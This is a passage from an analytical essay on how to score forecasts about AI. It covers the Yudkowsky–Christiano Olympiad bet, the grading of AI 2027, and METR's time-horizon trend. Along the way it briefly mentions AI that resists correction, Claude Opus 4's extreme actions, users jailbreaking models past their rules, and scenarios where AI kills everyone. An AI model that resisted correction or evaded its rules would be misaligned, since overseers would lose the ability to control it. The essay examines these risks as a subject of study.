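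"Iteration will always work" and "iteration will work until an AI can resist correction" both imply that iteration should have worked on GPT-5. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, and the successes so far don't favor either view. They do count against the view that even weak AI would be impossible to control.

The critics have a theory that rules out more observations. They argue that evolution can change an animal's motives only through its genes, while training adjusts every number that determines an AI's behaviour. They conclude that developers should get roughly what they train for, much as parents succeed in teaching their children not to lend money at interest when everyone in their society condemns it. S.K. answers that societies have condemned extramarital sex just as firmly, with less success. A reader who replied to Barnett and colleagues added that developers have much less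 precise control than this argument suggests, because they choose a fairly simple target and a fixed rule then adjusts the numbers.

If the critics are right, behaviour that developers have trained against should become rarer with each new model. The supplement's evidence on this is mixed. Claude Opus 4's most extreme actions were rare in the released version, but Anthropic reported that they were more common than in earlier models. Yudkowsky and Soares also write that no company had managed to stop users from *jailbreaking* its models (finding text that gets a model to ignore its rules). Barnett and colleagues dismiss that evidence because they see no reason to expect that hostile people will choose a superintelligence's inputs. It is strange to assume they won't, since anyone can talk to a public chatbot.

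A fairer test would use the critics' claim that faults will appear while people can still correct them. Suppose the critics predicted that 90% of the serious faults in new models will have appeared in a milder form in earlier models, and their opponents predicted 50%. Finding milder forerunners for 18 of the next 20 serious faults would favour the critics by about 1,600 to 1, while finding them for only 10 would favour their opponents by about 27,000 to 1.

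Yudkowsky and Soares might refuse the bet, because their argument concerns AI strong enough to resist correction, and these faults would all occur in weaker systems. But if the critics lost the bet, they would no longer have a good reason to expect a warning.

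## AI forecasts precise enough to be scored

We can score a forecast about AI if it specifies a quantity, a date, a probability and a rule for settling the result. Few people who argue about AI catastrophe have made forecasts like this, but in 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, each gave a probability that by 2025 an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students.

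### The Olympiad bet

Christiano set out the terms of his bet with Yudkowsky in early 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025, counting only AIs built before that year's contest. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google both announced gold-medal scores, and the prediction market on the question resolved to yes, with Christiano's agreement.

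The result favours Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's by 16 to 8, a likelihood ratio of 2, or one bit. If no AI had won gold, the result would have favoured Christiano's by 92 to 84, about an eighth of a bit. The table also includes a commenter on Christiano's post and two groups that answered a similar question in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The superforecasters are people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests.

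| Forecaster | Probability of gold | Score after the gold | Score if there had been none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commenter | 30% | −1.7 bits | −0.51 bits |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | −2.6 bits | −0.25 bits |
| Tournament's AI experts | 8.6% | −3.5 bits | −0.13 bits |
| Christiano | 8% | −3.6 bits | −0.12 bits |
| Tournament's superforecasters | 2.3% | −5.4 bits | −0.03 bits |

The commenter, who called the 30% "just an intuition", did best. Yudkowsky did better than Christiano but also thought gold was unlikely. No one was ever likely to learn much from the bet. Even if 16% was exactly the right probability, Yudkowsky would gain only 0.05 bits on average, so it would take about 20 such bets to gain one bit.

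Yudkowsky had at one point spoken of the technical capability existing "by end of 2025", while Christiano meant an AI built before the contest, as he explained in a comment on the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The difference mattered because, if an AI had first managed gold that autumn, they would have disagreed about who had won.

Christiano had also made a more confident prediction, giving only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. He defined this as problem 6, or problem 3 in certain cases, such as when problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. That was the case in 2024, when Google's system solved problem 6 but not problem 3. In 2025 the gold-medal systems failed on problem 6, so this prediction held up.

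The gold medal was weak evidence even about mathematical ability. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* points out that five of the six problems in 2025 were easy to medium by Olympiad standards, and that AI could already solve problems like these. The sixth was so hard that AI's failure to solve it ruled out only extremely rapid progress.

Christiano said in advance that a gold would raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI becomes vastly more capable very suddenly, from 30% to 50%. Since he gave gold only an 8% chance, a failure had to lower his hard takeoff probability by about 1.7 percentage points for the expected changes to balance. But he also said that we would learn little from the result about deep facts of intelligence. Neither forecast depended on what an AI would want, so someone who expected AI to be harmless could have given gold 30%.

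Yudkowsky and Christiano had looked for a better test. Yudkowsky doubted that the world economy would double within any four-year period before the world ended, and Christiano offered to bet on fast growth. But Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet before 2045 unless the world was clearly about to end.

### How *AI 2027* graded itself

Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors made many more predictions in *AI 2027*, a scenario they published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI automates programming and then becomes superintelligent during 2027, and in one of the two endings it kills everyone. Lifland said in an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that specific predictions are worth making even if each is unlikely.

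In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, early 2026), the two men compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. For each quantity, they estimated how fast reality had moved along the predicted path, so 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, AI's predicted score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best real score was 74.5%. Assuming a steady rise between the two predicted scores, progress was about a fifth as fast as predicted.

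OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted.

Lifland and Kokotajlo put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. They averaged over categories because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power. Averaging the predictions individually gives 75%, and their median is 84%. At 65% of the predicted pace, the events predicted for 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff shifted that range to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

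Some of these grades depend on which version of the forecast we use. Progress in the length of programming tasks that AI can do was 1.04 times as fast as in the authors' model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in their published graph, which contained an error. The category for how much AI speeds up software research scored only 17%. One of the graders attributed this mostly to their having lowered their estimate of the early-2025 speed-up, the starting point of the prediction, in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts.

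Other claims were too loose to grade properly. In the scenario, AI agents "struggle to get widespread usage" and are "impressive in theory" but unreliable. Lifland and Kokotajlo marked these claims as correct or broadly accurate, but they never specified how much usage would have proved them wrong. They admitted that a passage about how companies train AI to follow written rules was already true when they wrote it. They had also predicted no more unprovoked incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, but they couldn't decide whether Grok's "MechaHitler" episode counted, since users had partly provoked it.

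A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on LessWrong noticed that the claims about whether AI shares our aims were the hardest to grade, because nobody can measure this the way they measure a benchmark score. Yet the scenario's ending in which everyone dies depends on those claims. The grades are also less trustworthy because the people who wrote the scenario assigned them, particularly where the grade was "seems correct".

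By November 2026, progress looked less slow compared with the scenario, which had AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examined the real effect at one company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its central estimate, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that reality was several months ahead of the scenario.

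That conclusion is hasty because the two figures of 1.9 measure different things. The scenario's figure compares research with and without AI, while METR's compares recent progress, including any part that AI did not cause, with earlier progress. METR's result does count against the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's forecast, as reported by Mowshowitz, of a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

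### METR's trend as a hypothesis

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model should complete half the time. In March 2025 METR estimated that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *METR Time Horizons* recounts that METR also suggested, based on only six models, that the doubling time since 2024 might have been three to five months.

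These quantitative hypotheses could be compared with a result within a year. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released 14 months later. The table shows what each doubling time implies if we start from o1.

| Doubling time | Implied horizon in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.7 hours |
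| 5 months | 4.6 hours |
| 3 months | 17 hours |
| Measured for Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours (95% interval: 5 to 66) |

Growth was faster than the headline trend and roughly matched the tentative suggestion of a faster rate. People who simply extended the trend made better forecasts than those who expected it to flatten soon, though critics in 2025 had warned against reading too much into the chart.

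The wide interval was a sign that METR was running out of hard tasks. Ajeya Cotra, who works there, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that only 19 of the tasks would take a person more than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. Analysis choices also began to matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. By May, METR was calling measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

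Starting from a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, a doubling time of seven months implies 32 hours by December, and a doubling time of four months implies 68 hours. Both are far above 16 hours, so METR could no longer use its existing tasks to distinguish the two hypotheses.

Cotra's own forecasts had this problem. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. Seven weeks later she thought that was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours, "if we could measure this". The new guess specified a quantity and a date, but there was no way to check it.

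Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

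A minute of human time may not be a consistent unit of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, but above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. A model's time horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the growth since o1 look more impressive, because nearly all of it happened above 30 minutes.

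### Benchmarks and real work

The trend may not apply to ordinary work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic because a computer can score them all and none involves working with other people. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tests the trend against data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own research. He finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's trend are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He adds that the gap is widening, because the task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend implies.

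METR had expected some gap, because an expert who already knows a project can work up to ten times as fast as the programmers METR timed, but that is much less than a factor of 33.

Naam's conclusion about growth depends on the success rate he chose, though. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives these estimates for longer tasks:

| Length of task for a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
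|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, AI succeeded more often on the longer tasks than it had in March on tasks half as long, so the length it could manage at a low success rate more than doubled in seven months. If success falls at a steady rate as tasks get longer, that length roughly quadrupled, which is as fast as METR's recent trend. AI may therefore be improving quickly at long tasks even if it is becoming reliable slowly. Success also varied widely by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for some kinds of programming.

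### Forecasts from people who expect less

Sceptics have made dated predictions too. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes the psychologist Gary Marcus, who said that no single system would solve more than four of the ten "Marcus-Brundage tasks" by the end of 2025. The tasks come from his bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, which runs to the end of 2027, and include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The prediction has a number and a date, but someone has to judge whether a screenplay is good enough. Marcus also gave no probability, so we can mark him right or wrong but can't compute a score.

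*My AI Predictions for 2027* put some predictions on record to prevent later accusations of hindsight. One was that AI would still not be "meaningfully self-improving" by the end of 2027. METR's report on Anthropic shows how hard this would be to settle. If AI helps people improve AI twice as fast, some will call that meaningful self-improvement, and others will say that people are still doing the improving.

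In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. A forecasting contest could provide evidence for or against this prediction, but they give no date and don't define "meaningfully".

People who expect disaster can make equally vague forecasts. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Christiano, by then on OpenAI's board, as saying in November 2026 that there was "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. He gave a deadline but no numerical probability. If he meant 5%, six months without such a disaster would barely count against his forecast. If he meant 30%, the same result would favour a forecast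 of 1% over his by 99 to 70.

Groups of forecasters have sometimes been too cautious about AI and sometimes too excited. The tournament's superforecasters badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In a 2025 survey, forecasters predicted a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the result was 81%. But they underestimated AI companies' total revenue by about half.

### From near-term success to the larger theory

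The tournament also asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster said 0.38% and the median AI expert said 3%. The experts did better on the Olympiad question, with 8.6% against the superforecasters' 2.3%. That result bears on how fast AI improves, but extinction also depends on many other things, so it isn't enough reason to trust the experts more on that question.

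To see how much we can learn from successful forecasts of AI progress, suppose we start with three theories, and AI then improves quickly for several years.

| Theory | Prior | Probability of fast progress | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 60% | 20% | 27% |
| Fast progress, people stay in control | 30% | 80% | 55% |
| Fast progress, catastrophe | 10% | 80% | 18% |

The probability of catastrophe rises from 10% to 18%, because the slow theory predicted the progress badly. But the two fast theories predicted it equally well, so the odds between them stay at 3 to 1. More evidence of this kind can never raise the probability of catastrophe above 25%. The same limit applies to Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of the next five years, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises for getting nearly everything right, apart from a few dates and a wave of AI propaganda that did not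 appear.

Success on benchmarks may not distinguish the fast theories from the slow one. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that someone who thinks benchmarks reveal little about real ability can expect human-level AI to take decades without expecting benchmark scores to rise slowly. It describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, the company whose founders called the case for doom unfalsifiable.

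A forecast about real research would therefore be a better test of speed. One could forecast, for example, that OpenAI's agents will reach 80% success on one-hour research tasks by October 2027. Starting from Naam's 16 minutes, the task length would reach about two hours by then if it doubles every four months, but only about half an hour if it doubles every year. Both sides would have to agree on the method beforehand, since OpenAI changed its own between September and November 2026.

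Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* offers a bolder test, putting the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Suppose he means 45% and a sceptic says 2%. If it happens, the result will favour Mowshowitz by more than 22 to 1. If it doesn't, the result will favour the sceptic by only 98 to 55, or about 1.8 to 1, so the sceptic would need several such results to offset one in Mowshowitz's favour.

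Neither forecast would test the disagreement between people who all expect fast progress but differ on whether AI will stay under control. These people need to bet on how AI behaves, for instance on whether its serious faults appear first in a milder form.

Forecasts also need results that outsiders can check. OpenAI published its success rates and thinks companies should have to report such figures. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help competitors. Until companies publish this kind of evidence, outsiders may be unable to settle even a perfectly worded forecast about their research.
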